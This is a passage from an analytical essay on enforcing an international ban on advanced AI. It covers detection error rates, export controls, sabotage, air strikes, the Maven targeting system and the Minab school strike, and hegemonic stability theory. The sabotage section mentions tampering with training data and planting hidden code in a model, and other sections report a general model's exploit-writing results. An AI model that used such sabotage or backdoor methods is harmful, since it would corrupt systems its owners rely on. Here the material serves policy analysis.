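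So the choice of enforcer affects *p* at least as much as the quality of its tools does. The joint American and Chinese regime that Scher and colleagues propose could use all six layers, while Turchin's single state would have one and part of another.

Even under the joint regime, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Members could request challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But every challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council. Blocking one would look bad, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption might justify pressure or sanctions, but inspectors still would not know what was in the building.

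### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the enforcer's software examines 10,000 buildings that might contain a forbidden cluster, and 10 of them do. The software catches 95% of the covert sites and wrongly flags only 2% of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented and generous to the software.

It would flag 9.5 of the 10 covert sites on average. It would also flag 2% of the 9,990 innocent buildings, which is about 200. Of roughly 209 flags, fewer than 5% would be real. In general, if *b* is the share of sites that are covert, *t* the share of covert sites that the tool catches and *f* the share of innocent sites that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are real is:

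*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because *b* is tiny here, the share of flags that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching every covert site instead of 95% would barely change it. For half the flags to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent building in a thousand.

People would therefore have to check the flagged buildings, and the draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If all 209 buildings were in the same country, checking them would take more than ten years. If inspectors picked 20 at random, a given covert site would have about a 9% chance of being flagged and visited in the first year. The deterrence formula should use this figure for *p*, which is far below the 80% used as an example earlier. The limit matters less if the flagged buildings are spread over many countries, or if governments honestly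 search their own territory.

A second source of evidence would help a great deal. Suppose the enforcer also checks each flagged building against chip sales records, and this check has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. About 13 buildings would remain, nine of them actual covert sites, and 20 inspections would cover them all. The chance of catching a given covert site would rise to about 90%. But on average one of the ten would still escape, and one may be enough to end the ban.

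The two checks would also probably not fail independently, because a careful project would try to hide from both. And a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden training run in 12 days, before inspectors had worked through even a short list.

### Models that already exist

Running a model is much harder to police than training one. *The Closing Window* estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A project that only runs a model needs no new data center, little electricity and few staff, so it leaves few of the traces described above.

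The draft agreement's cluster limit was not designed for this problem. It would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up around 1,000 gigabytes. So a legal, unmonitored cluster could probably hold one of these models.

Weights are also easy to copy, so a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way to prove it to its rivals. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and accept that inspectors can't stop people from using those whose weights are public. Their limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training is instead meant to prevent large modifications.

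Inspectors at monitored sites could see that chips were running a model and not training one, but they would still have to work out what the model was doing. Helping to design a better training method and fixing an ordinary program both involve writing code, and they put similar loads on the chips. AI companies already screen requests for signs of dangerous use, such as work on biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how complete this screening is.

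In August 2025 they thought this mattered less, because it was not obvious that just running existing models could advance superintelligence much. That assumption looks less safe now, since Amodei reported in June 2026 that general models write most of the code at major AI companies. But writing code is only part of AI research, and *The Closing Window*, also from 2026, still treats existing models as not dangerous enough to need monitoring while they run.

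The same paper warns that simply running a model able to automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms, which would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. The paper expects the temptation to build such a model to be especially strong, because its danger may be less obvious than that of a system that can do great harm directly.

AI models could undermine a ban well before they can do all of the research. A ban is especially vulnerable to work that makes training cheaper, and much of that work is coding and running experiments. Existing models could probably already speed it up, especially for a small covert team that could not hire many people.

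What the enforcer would have to look for depends on what the ban forbids. A ban on superintelligence could let existing models keep running if the enforcer could stop people from using them for AI research. A ban on general AI agents would be harder to enforce because some existing models may already come close to meeting the definition. The enforcer would then have to look for copies of those models as well as data centers.

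Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one well-guarded data center and monitoring everything that happens there. This could work for the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are not available for download. It would require the companies' cooperation and protection against theft by other governments, and it would do nothing about models whose weights are already public. To police those, inspectors would have to monitor clusters smaller than 16 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues rate even the present limit as hard to enforce.

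## Stopping forbidden AI work with narrow tools

The enforcer's chance *s* of stopping a covert project it has found depends mostly on where the project is and who is behind it. If a company is training a forbidden model in a country that supports the ban, the local police can shut the project down. If a government is behind the project, the enforcer must change that government's mind or damage the project without its consent. Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls, go on to diplomacy and sanctions, and disrupt the project itself only if those failed. Narrow AI can help at every stage by finding chips, companies, software flaws and buildings. It helps much less when the enforcer already knows where the project is but fears the consequences of attacking it.

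### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls keep a country from buying AI chips or the machines that make them. The narrow tools that trace missing chips can also help expose the front companies that smugglers use. Enforcing these controls carries little risk of war, even against a nuclear-armed state, because the enforcer only has to refuse a sale. The country could try to make its own chips, but Scher and colleagues expect that to be slow and easy to notice.

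Export controls only affect new chips, so they are better at keeping new countries out of AI development than at stopping those already doing it, such as China. A country that already has 1,000 H100s can finish a forbidden training run in 12 days without getting any more.

Sanctions raise *L*, the loss a government suffers for breaking the ban. Software that traces payments could help the enforcer find the banks and suppliers behind a project, but it could not persuade other countries to give up their trade with the violator. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance might also put up with years of hardship. Sanctions might deter a government from starting a project or wear it down over a long one, but they work slowly and are unlikely to interrupt a training run that takes weeks. The size of the target's economy matters more here than its nuclear weapons,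 since sanctions against China would be expensive for the countries imposing them.

### Seizing chips or switching them off

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world got rid of its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country that later broke the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and because keeping the chips would let people go on using existing AI.

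An enforcer could still seize the chips of a single project. Narrow tools can identify which building to search, but people have to enter it. That takes a warrant if the country cooperates and soldiers if it doesn't, and an enforcer could hardly send soldiers into a nuclear-armed state to seize chips.

A remote switch would avoid the problem, but it would have to work on chips whose owners don't want it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest updating chips' built-in software so that they report their location. Scher and colleagues think owners could get around today's technology, for instance by refusing to install the update. Until something better exists, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site or leave the chips switched off.

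Seizure also leaves the researchers and any copies of the model's weights untouched. Scher and colleagues mention two precedents for dealing with researchers. In the Alsos Mission, at the end of the Second World War, Britain and the United States captured German nuclear scientists. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work. Paying researchers would be possible in more countries than capturing them, though a government determined to build superintelligence could stop its researchers from accepting the money.

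### Sabotage over computer networks

Hendrycks and colleagues describe forms of sabotage that a project's owners might not notice. A blackmailed employee could tamper with the training data, or hackers could interfere with training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Because training is unpredictable, the owners might not suspect an attack, but the enforcer might also struggle to tell whether its sabotage had worked. Damage to a cooling system or a nearby power plant would be easier to confirm, but the owners would notice it too. Delaney adds that a saboteur could plant hidden code in a model, or just claim to have done so, and the owners might then not trust the model with military work.

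Narrow tools can help hackers find a way in. Programs called fuzzers, for example, feed software huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes, which often reveal flaws that an attacker can use. Fuzzers are little help against a network with no outside connection, where an attacker will probably need an insider. Fuzzers also cannot make the damage permanent, because the owners can repair it and start again.

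That is a serious weakness in a ban that may have to last for decades. Suppose each successful attack delays a project by two years. The enforcer would need about ten successes in twenty years. If each attack had a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed is only about 60%.

Sabotage is probably the strongest measure that the enforcer could use against a nuclear-armed state without a serious risk of war. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside current practice. Sabotage still carries some risk, because the targeted data centers may also support the country's economy and armed forces, and its leaders could see the sabotage as the start of a larger attack.

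### Air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend a large above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller projects are easier to bury and hide.

A strike also has to destroy nearly every chip. If it destroyed 99% of the chips in a data center with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1,000 could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days once their owner had found power, cooling and a network for them. That would be enough to break the ban, though superintelligence might take far more computing.

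Narrow AI can improve target lists and speed up planning, but it can't detect from the air what computers in a building are running or erase researchers' knowledge. Bombing has had mixed results against nuclear programs for similar reasons.

It also can't protect the enforcer from retaliation, which rules out strikes on a nuclear-armed state in all but the most desperate circumstances. Like Fearon, Delaney expects even very advanced AI to struggle to disarm a nuclear power, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attempt by an early superintelligence. Narrow tools would presumably do worse.

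The threat of a strike might still have some effect. Delaney points out that threats against AI projects lack an obvious trigger, so a country could enlarge its data centers and training runs little by little without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. A ban with a numerical training limit would supply a trigger, provided the enforcer could prove that the country had exceeded the limit.

### The Maven system and the Minab school strike

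The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is the best recent evidence of what AI adds to air strikes. American planners used the Maven Smart System, a product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place.

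Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program, which can suggest targets and help staff choose weapons. This cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

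*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, but that the strikes settled little. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

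A girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab was one of the first day's targets. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170. Many people at first suspected that AI was to blame, partly because Maven used Claude, Anthropic's general language model.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people rather than AI. They believe the site was on a list of fixed targets that American analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and software that compared old and new images might have caught the change.

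The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, gives a more specific explanation. An analyst reported changes at the site in 2019, but used a software tool not linked to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role.

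Other press reports, which O'Connor summarizes, cite officials who listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Military leaders had still not ordered the standard intelligence review by mid-July, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent. An official account might settle the dispute, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. In September, a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the U.S. had committed war crimes (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly before the strike.

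The evidence so far points more to an old error in human-kept records than to AI picking out a school. The pace of the campaign may still have made the error harder to catch. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed them up if it just copies existing procedures.

An enforcer of a ban would probably have a few dozen suspected sites and some time to check each one, so Maven's speed would help little. Being wrong about what is inside a building, as happened at Minab, would be a much greater danger than being slow. In the earlier example, two independent checks left 13 suspicious buildings, nine of which were real covert sites, so bombing all 13 would have destroyed four innocent ones. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software will check targets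 against public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to people. This is a good use for a narrow tool, and it might have saved the school. It would work less well against a covert AI project, whose owners would make sure public records showed something harmless.

### Whether the enforcer's tools can stay narrow

Maven was already not a purely narrow system, since Claude scanned and summarized documents for it. Hacking is a harder case, because the strongest recent hacking ability came from a general model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of it. In one, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos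 Preview for this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

Carlini and colleagues also provide a rare comparison with narrow tools. FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, is one of the most thoroughly tested pieces of software in the world, and much of that testing uses fuzzers. The fuzzers and human reviewers had all missed a 16-year-old flaw. Mythos Preview found it and several others in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000 in total. That flaw would be difficult to exploit, so it is better evidence that the model can find weaknesses than that it can exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some skeptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is also a general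 model, so its results don't show that narrow tools could do as well.

These results suggest that general ability brings hacking ability with it. They don't prove that strong hacking requires general ability, and somebody might yet build an excellent specialized hacking system. But such a system would have to understand unfamiliar code, plan many steps ahead and write its own programs. It could probably help with AI research too, which the ban is supposed to prevent.

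Narrow tools may still be enough against weak violators. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, came years before any model like Mythos Preview. Human planners with satellite photographs and missiles can destroy a data center without any AI, and a small country that imports its chips can't easily replace them. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could suppress AI development elsewhere. The blogger foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, reports a view that small open models can do similar hacking with the right setup. If so, the enforcer might not need the most capable systems, though even small language models are not strictly narrow.

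It is also unclear how much a general model would add against a well-guarded project. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, according to Tom Quinn's report for the technology site Digit.

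The enforcer would have the most difficulty against a strong state that used its own general models to find and fix flaws in its networks. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. If this is right, an enforcer limited to narrow tools would find fewer and fewer ways into such a state's projects.

### Staying narrow, claiming an exemption or sharing control

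If the best tools are general, the enforcer has three choices. One is to obey its own ban and use only narrow tools. Other governments would then find its promises easier to believe, but a covert project might overtake it. If the project's algorithms improved threefold a year, the historical rate, it would need only a ninth as many operations for the same capability after two years, while the enforcer could improve only its specialized tools.

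How much the enforcer gives up with this choice depends on what the ban covers. Scher and colleagues' draft lets people keep using existing models, so the enforcer could keep using a model like Mythos Preview without training a better one. A ban on general AI agents might forbid even that.

The enforcer could instead exempt itself and keep general systems for its own security services. Many governments would want to, because armed forces value abilities like hacking, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out in arguing against voluntary pauses. Even Scher and colleagues' draft agreement makes a small concession of this kind by allowing lighter monitoring at sensitive data centers, partly because militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any inspectors. Somebody would still have to verify that these sites were not doing dangerous AI work, and Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement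 could suffer if countries thought the arrangement unfair.

A full exemption would go much further. The main reason for the ban, that nobody yet knows how to control very capable AI, would apply equally to the enforcer's own systems. An exemption would also give other governments more reason to fear the enforcer, which raises *q*, the chance they see of being punished even if they obey. Suppose the gain from cheating equals the loss from being stopped, and the exemption raises *q* from zero to 0.2. The value of *p* × *s* needed for deterrence then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so general systems would have to raise *p* × *s* by at least 0.1 to offset that fear.

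Under the remaining option, several governments would control the general systems together. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", an international consortium named after the European physics laboratory, but say that it has attracted less interest from policymakers than an American national project. Scher and colleagues would consider a globally monitored AI project only at the end of a long halt, because they think an international body would be no better than anyone else at aligning advanced AI. Joint control would make it harder for one country to misuse the systems, but would not make the systems safer.

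The partners could reduce that danger by sharing only models that already exist. But each partner would still learn which flaws the joint hacking tools exploited and could fix them at home, so the tools would work only against other countries. If the partners were the United States and China, the two countries best able to break the ban would be the hardest to sabotage, and each would have a reason to secretly keep a better system for use against the other.

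## Why a dominant state might pay to enforce a ban

To find and stop covert projects, the enforcer would have to pay for satellites and inspectors, lose trade whenever it imposed sanctions, and accept some risk of war. A country that contributed nothing would be just as safe from a disaster as the country that paid, so every government has a reason to leave enforcement to others.

Economists would call that safety a *public good*, meaning that nobody can stop people who don't pay from benefiting, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Clean air is a standard example. People who benefit without paying are *free riders*, and if there are too many of them, too little of the good is provided. Governments can get around this at home by taxing their citizens, but no authority can tax countries to pay for a ban.

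Suppose a ban is worth 100 units to the world and costs 30 to enforce. If a hundred countries share the benefit equally, each gains 1, so none will pay 30, and each may hope that others will. But a state that gets 40% of the benefit will pay the whole 30 alone, because it still gains 10. The remaining countries get the other 60 without paying.

### Kindleberger, Gilpin and the dominant state

A *hegemon* is a state powerful enough to set and uphold international rules largely by itself. *Hegemonic stability theory* is the claim that international order depends on a hegemon willing to uphold it. In *A Really Big Question*, a history of the idea, Cohen (2008) mostly credits the economist Charles Kindleberger, who had helped design the Marshall Plan, the American program that paid for Europe's recovery after the Second World War.

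In a 1973 book, Kindleberger argued that the depression that began in 1929 was so deep and long because no country led the world economy. A leader needed to keep its market open to other countries' goods, go on lending abroad in bad times and supply emergency money in a crisis. Britain had held the world economy together in the nineteenth century but could no longer afford to, and the United States had the money but was unwilling.

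In May 1931, for example, banks began to fail in Austria, and the failures spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. A central bank can stop a panic like this at home by lending freely, but Kindleberger (1988) recalls in *The 1930s and the 1980s* that nobody did this internationally. The newly founded Bank for International Settlements tried to arrange loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to central Europe, and the United States and France had not yet recognized their international responsibilities. In a passage of his 1973 book quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1973), Kindleberger describes France as too small to have responsibility forced on it but too big to ignore it safely. Several countries that have good AI researchers but could not police the world would be in a similar position today.

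Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". He expected the stabilizing state to carry more than its share of the costs and thought everybody would gain. Later writers call this the *benevolent* version of the theory.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin thought that powerful states lead because it serves their own interests. In this *coercive* version, the hegemon can threaten to cut off trade or investment unless others share the costs. If a hegemon with 40% of the benefit makes other countries pay 20 of the 30 in costs, it comes out 30 ahead instead of 10. The others gain 40 instead of 60, so everyone is still better off than without a ban.

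Coercion matters more when the hegemon would not pay alone. A state with 20% of the benefit would lose 10 by paying the full 30, but it would enforce the ban if it could collect more than 10 from the others. If it collected 70, the rest of the world, with 80% of the benefit, would be only 10 better off than without a ban, and countries that had expected little from it might be worse off. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, notes that in the coercive version of the theory, most or even all of the benefit may go to the hegemon.

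*The Political Economy of International Relations* (Gilpin, 1987) argues that an open world economy needs a dominant state, a commitment by that state to open markets, and other major powers that also want them. The dominant state can encourage these powers to follow the rules but can't compel them. A ban on general AI would presumably also need a committed enforcer and other major powers that saw some advantage in it. The theory therefore gives little support to Turchin's plan, in which one state would impose a ban on nuclear-armed rivals that didn't want it.

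### Two states in place of one

Kindleberger's argument explains why a public good needs somebody who gains enough to pay for it, but not why that has to be a single country. The political scientist Robert Keohane made this objection in a 1984 book arguing that cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, took it further. Both versions of the theory assume that the issue is a public good and that countries can't act collectively to supply it. Snidal thought the public good assumption limited the theory to certain issues, and that even on those issues countries probably could act collectively. He therefore saw hegemonic stability as only a special case of international cooperation.

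Suppose a ban produces a total benefit of 100 and costs 30 to enforce, and the hegemon's share of the benefit falls from 40% to 20%. It now gains only 20, so it stops paying and the ban collapses. But if another state also has a 20% share, the two can split the cost, each paying 15 for a gain of 20. If either stopped paying, the other would have to pay 30 for a gain of 20 and would stop too. Both would then lose their net gain of 5, so both keep paying.

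A third state with 20% undermines this. If all three split the cost, each pays 10 and comes out 10 ahead. But if one drops out, the other two still do better by paying 15 each than by letting the ban fail. The state that left gets its 20 for free, so each would prefer to be the one that leaves. The other two could threaten to end the ban unless the third comes back, but the third knows that carrying out the threat would leave them each 5 worse off. If two states hold out at once, the last one won't pay alone and the ban fails.

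| Who pays the 30 | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| One state with 40% of the benefit | 10 | 60 in total |
| Nobody, because the largest share is 20% | No ban | No ban |
| Two states with 20% each | 5 | 60 in total |
| Three states with 20% each | 10 | 40 in total |
| Two of those three, after one drops out | 5 | 20 for the state that left, 40 for the rest |

The cost of enforcement affects how many states can share it before one can leave and still benefit from the ban. Let *V* be the ban's value to the world, *a* each member's share of that value and *C* the cost of enforcement. A group of *n* equal members gains enough to pay if *n* × *aV* is greater than *C*. Every member is indispensable if the others would not gain enough to pay without it, which happens when (*n* − 1) × *aV* is less than *C*. With a gain of 20 each and a cost of 30, only a group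 of two meets both conditions. If enforcement cost 50, two states would not be enough. Three would each pay about 16.7 for a gain of 20, and enforcement would fail if any of them left. A more expensive ban could therefore hold a slightly larger group together, as long as it was still worth paying for.

Thomas Schelling had a similar idea in 1978, according to Cohen. His "k-group" is a core of states small enough for each member to make its contribution depend on the others'. The joint American and Chinese regime that Scher and colleagues propose is the obvious candidate for such a group, and two seems a sensible number to start with, at least while no third country matters as much. Each partner would have to be able to see whether the other was contributing its share. Contributions to sanctions and inspections would be easy to check, but secret intelligence work would be hard to check.

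Snidal also argued that a hegemon's decline could lead to a better and fairer result for everyone. Suppose stricter enforcement would raise the ban's value from 100 to 130 and its cost from 30 to 50. A state that gets 40% of the benefit would gain only 12, so it wouldn't pay the extra 20. If a rival grew until it also got 40%, each could pay 10 to gain 12, and the rest of the world would be safer too. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agree that cooperation can outlast a hegemon, but they think Snidal defended this conclusion badly and offer a different model.

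Gilpin remained skeptical about shared leadership. According to *Robert Gilpin and International Relations* (2012), a collection of essays edited by Danspeckgruber, he liked to tell his graduate students that "three heads are not better than one", referring to attempts by the United States, West Germany and Japan to coordinate their policies. The arithmetic above suggests he was right to worry about three states sharing leadership, but it is more favorable to two.

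### What the tests of the theory found

The theory is hard to test because there have been few hegemons. Gilpin counts only two hegemonies that produced an open world economy, Britain's from 1815 to 1914 and America's after 1945. With two cases, almost anything else Britain and the United States had in common could also explain the result.

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, tested his argument that trade is more open when one state dominates. He divided the years from 1820 to the 1970s into six periods and found that the argument explained only half of them.

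Eichengreen compared three monetary systems: the British-led gold standard before 1914, the unstable system between the world wars, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, which the United States led until 1971. He found that a dominant economy sometimes helped a system run smoothly. But governments had to negotiate and collaborate even when one of them dominated, which the simple theory doesn't explain. He also found that a dominant economy's efforts to stabilize the system tended to weaken its ability to keep doing so.

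The most direct test of the theory was a prediction that Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner made in the 1970s. They thought the United States was losing its dominance and expected the world economy to become less open as a result. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) compared this prediction with what happened. The American share of the output of the OECD, a group of rich countries, fell from 57.7% in 1953 to 40.4% in 1970, then stayed near 40% until 1986. World trade kept growing faster than world output, at 2.9% a year against 2.1% between 1980 and 1987. Tariffs stayed very low, though other trade barriers may have risen.

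These figures could count against the theory, because openness survived a large fall in America's lead. They could also support it, because the United States was still by far the largest economy and arguably still a hegemon. Webb and Krasner admit that the answer depends on how one classifies the United States. The theory sets no minimum lead for a hegemon, so its defenders can explain away most results.

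By 2008 many scholars had given up on hegemonic stability theory. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) call it "rather thoroughly discredited" and say that tests of it on trade have had mixed results. They add that the evidence on whether a dominant power prevents major wars is contested, though some statistical work supports the idea. Their model suggests that a very strong leader forms a small coalition whose members each contribute a lot, while a weaker leader forms a wider one whose members contribute less.

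A broad coalition with weak obligations would be a poor substitute when the goal is a ban. A trade agreement among many countries can be useful even if it requires little of them, but an AI agreement that most countries joined would fail at its purpose if it allowed large unmonitored clusters, because they could be used to develop general AI.

A dominant state might still enforce a ban, but this record is a reason not to assume that a dominant state will supply public goods just because it can, or that a ban needs a dominant state. Most of the evidence is also about trade and money, where countries can tolerate a fair amount of cheating.

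### How well a ban fits the theory

Protection from a disaster is a purer public good than open trade. As Stone and colleagues point out, countries willing to pay for it can often keep free riders out of an agreement, for instance by making trade deals only with those who cooperate. An enforcer couldn't exclude any country from protection against a disaster, but it could reserve the most advanced chips and its best narrow tools for countries that shared the costs, much as Amodei's coalition would.

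Dividing the benefit into shares makes sense for trade but fits the prevention of human extinction less well, because extinction would cost every government everything it cares about, however small its economy. A government that took this danger seriously would want to pay for the ban whatever its share of world output. There might then be plenty of willing countries but a shortage of countries able to enforce the ban.

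On the other hand, leaders who think the danger is remote will place little value on the ban, and a successful ban would give them no new reason to change their minds. Voters would see what the ban cost but not the disaster it prevented. Gilpin argues that a hegemon's leadership weakens when the costs of leading begin to exceed the perceived benefits, or when its citizens believe that other countries are cheating.

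A hegemon might also decide that small violators aren't worth punishing. In a model by Eichengreen, countries share a stable monetary system, and any of them can devalue its currency to win output from the others. Devaluing damages the system, and each country bears that damage in proportion to its size. Suppose devaluing wins 10 units of output and does 30 units of damage. A country with a fifth of the world economy bears only 6 of the damage, so it gains 4 by devaluing. A country with the other four fifths would win back 10 by retaliating but bear 24 of the new damage, so it doesn't retaliate. If the two countries were the same size, each would bear 15 of the damage from devaluing, so neither would devalue.

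A ban differs from the model because stopping a covert project protects the public good, whereas retaliation in the model damages it further. Even a small violator could also end the ban. But Eichengreen's worry applies to sanctions, which would hurt the enforcer's own economy, so it might be tempted to overlook violations by an important trading partner.

### Denying rivals power and giving up general AI

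A ban would also benefit the enforcer privately by keeping rivals from gaining a new source of power. Webb and Krasner describe a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States tried to stop the sale of goods that could strengthen the Soviet economy or armed forces. It kept this up even though the policy annoyed its allies and American exporters lost business to European and Japanese competitors who faced looser rules. American leaders were willing to give up some growth to keep a rival from catching up.

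This makes a dominant state more likely to pay, but it also changes how other countries see the ban. Gilpin thought that a hegemon's system weakens when other countries come to see its actions as self-serving. A government told to give up general AI for everyone's safety might well notice that the ban would also keep its main rival dominant. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry has argued that dominant states can win lasting support by restraining themselves, but that is a separate question from whether they want to pay at all.

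The Soviet case is an incomplete precedent because the United States kept using the goods it refused to sell. A state enforcing a ban that applied to everyone would have to give up general AI too. Britain is a closer precedent in this respect, because it outlawed its own slave trade before spending decades suppressing other countries' trade.

Let *R* be what the enforcer gains by denying rivals general AI and *F* what it forgoes by not building such AI itself. If there would be no ban without it, the state gains by enforcing one when:

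*aV* + *R* > *C* + *F*

The state with 40% of the benefit was 10 ahead before counting *R* and *F*. If general AI would have been worth 25 to it, it is 15 behind and will enforce the ban only if keeping rivals back is worth more than 15. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *F*, which might be enormous. *F* would be smaller under Scher and colleagues' draft because it leaves existing models in use.

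*F* is probably highest for the country best able to enforce a ban, because a state with the best narrow tools, chips and engineers is also likely to be closest to general AI and to expect the most from it. In the 1930s, the country willing to lead was too weak, and the strong one was unwilling. With AI, the strength that lets a state enforce the ban could also make it unwilling to do so. *Prepare For The Global Euro*, a commentary by Basis Point Insight, argues that today's hegemon already refuses to supply global public goods and has no obvious successor.

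A leading state could keep *R* and avoid *F* by exempting itself from the ban. On this narrow calculation, that is its best choice, even though it would frighten other governments.

Whether two rivals would gain from enforcing a ban together depends on why they want general AI. If they want it mainly for a military edge, each one's gain is largely the other's loss. If both gave it up, *R* would roughly cancel *F*, and each would still be 5 ahead from splitting the cost of enforcement. But if they want it for medicine and economic growth, a rival's restraint doesn't make up for their own losses. *F* would be much larger than *R*, and the 5 would be far too little to keep them in the agreement.

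## How Britain used its navy to suppress the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the closest historical case of a state using superiority in one field to make other countries obey a ban. Parliament outlawed the British slave trade in 1807, and the Royal Navy, then the strongest in the world, spent the next sixty years trying to stop foreign slave trading. The trade ended, but the patrols caught a minority of the slave ships, and the last big markets closed only when Brazil and Cuba acted against the trade on land.

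Britain had a lot to lose by ending its slave trade. British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, largely with slave labor (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*). Abolitionists expected other countries to follow Britain's example, but most did not, and American, French and Spanish traders took over the markets the British had left.

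### Wartime seizures and the Le Louis judgment

Until 1815 Britain was at war with most of the slave-trading countries, and the law of the time let a country at war search neutral ships. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman 2006) describes how Robert Thorpe, the chief judge of a British naval court in Freetown, used these wartime powers to confiscate foreign slave ships. Shipowners in Havana complained that the court had taken more than 200 Spanish vessels, although Spain was by then fighting on Britain's side.

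In October 1815 a senior admiralty lawyer advised the government that no English court had ever accepted a right to seize genuinely Spanish slave ships. Britain instead paid Portugal and Spain to cooperate. Portugal received £300,000 in 1815 and agreed to stop trading in slaves north of the equator. Spain received £400,000 under an 1817 treaty and agreed to outlaw its slave trade from May 1820. Both payments were officially compensation for seized ships.

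The courts then barred Britain from seizing foreign ships in peacetime without consent. In March 1816 a British vessel stopped a French ship, Le Louis, off what is now Liberia. The crew fought back and killed eight of the British, according to the law report of *Le Louis* (High Court of Admiralty, 1817). The Freetown court confiscated the ship, but its owners appealed to London and won. The judge, Sir William Scott, held that all states have an equal right to use the high seas and that no British law could take that right away from foreigners. He warned against "a moral crusade of converting other nations by acts of unlawful force".

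Scott allowed two exceptions, for war and for threats to a state's own security. The second did not help Britain, because nobody could plausibly argue that French slave traders endangered it. A government enforcing a ban on general AI would claim that kind of danger, so Scott's reasoning would restrain that government less than it restrained Britain. Modern law on the use of force sets separate limits.

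According to the research project Securing Europe, Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, had also tried to get around the problem by arguing that slave traders, like pirates, were enemies of humanity whom any navy could seize. Too few governments agreed.

### Treaties and mixed courts

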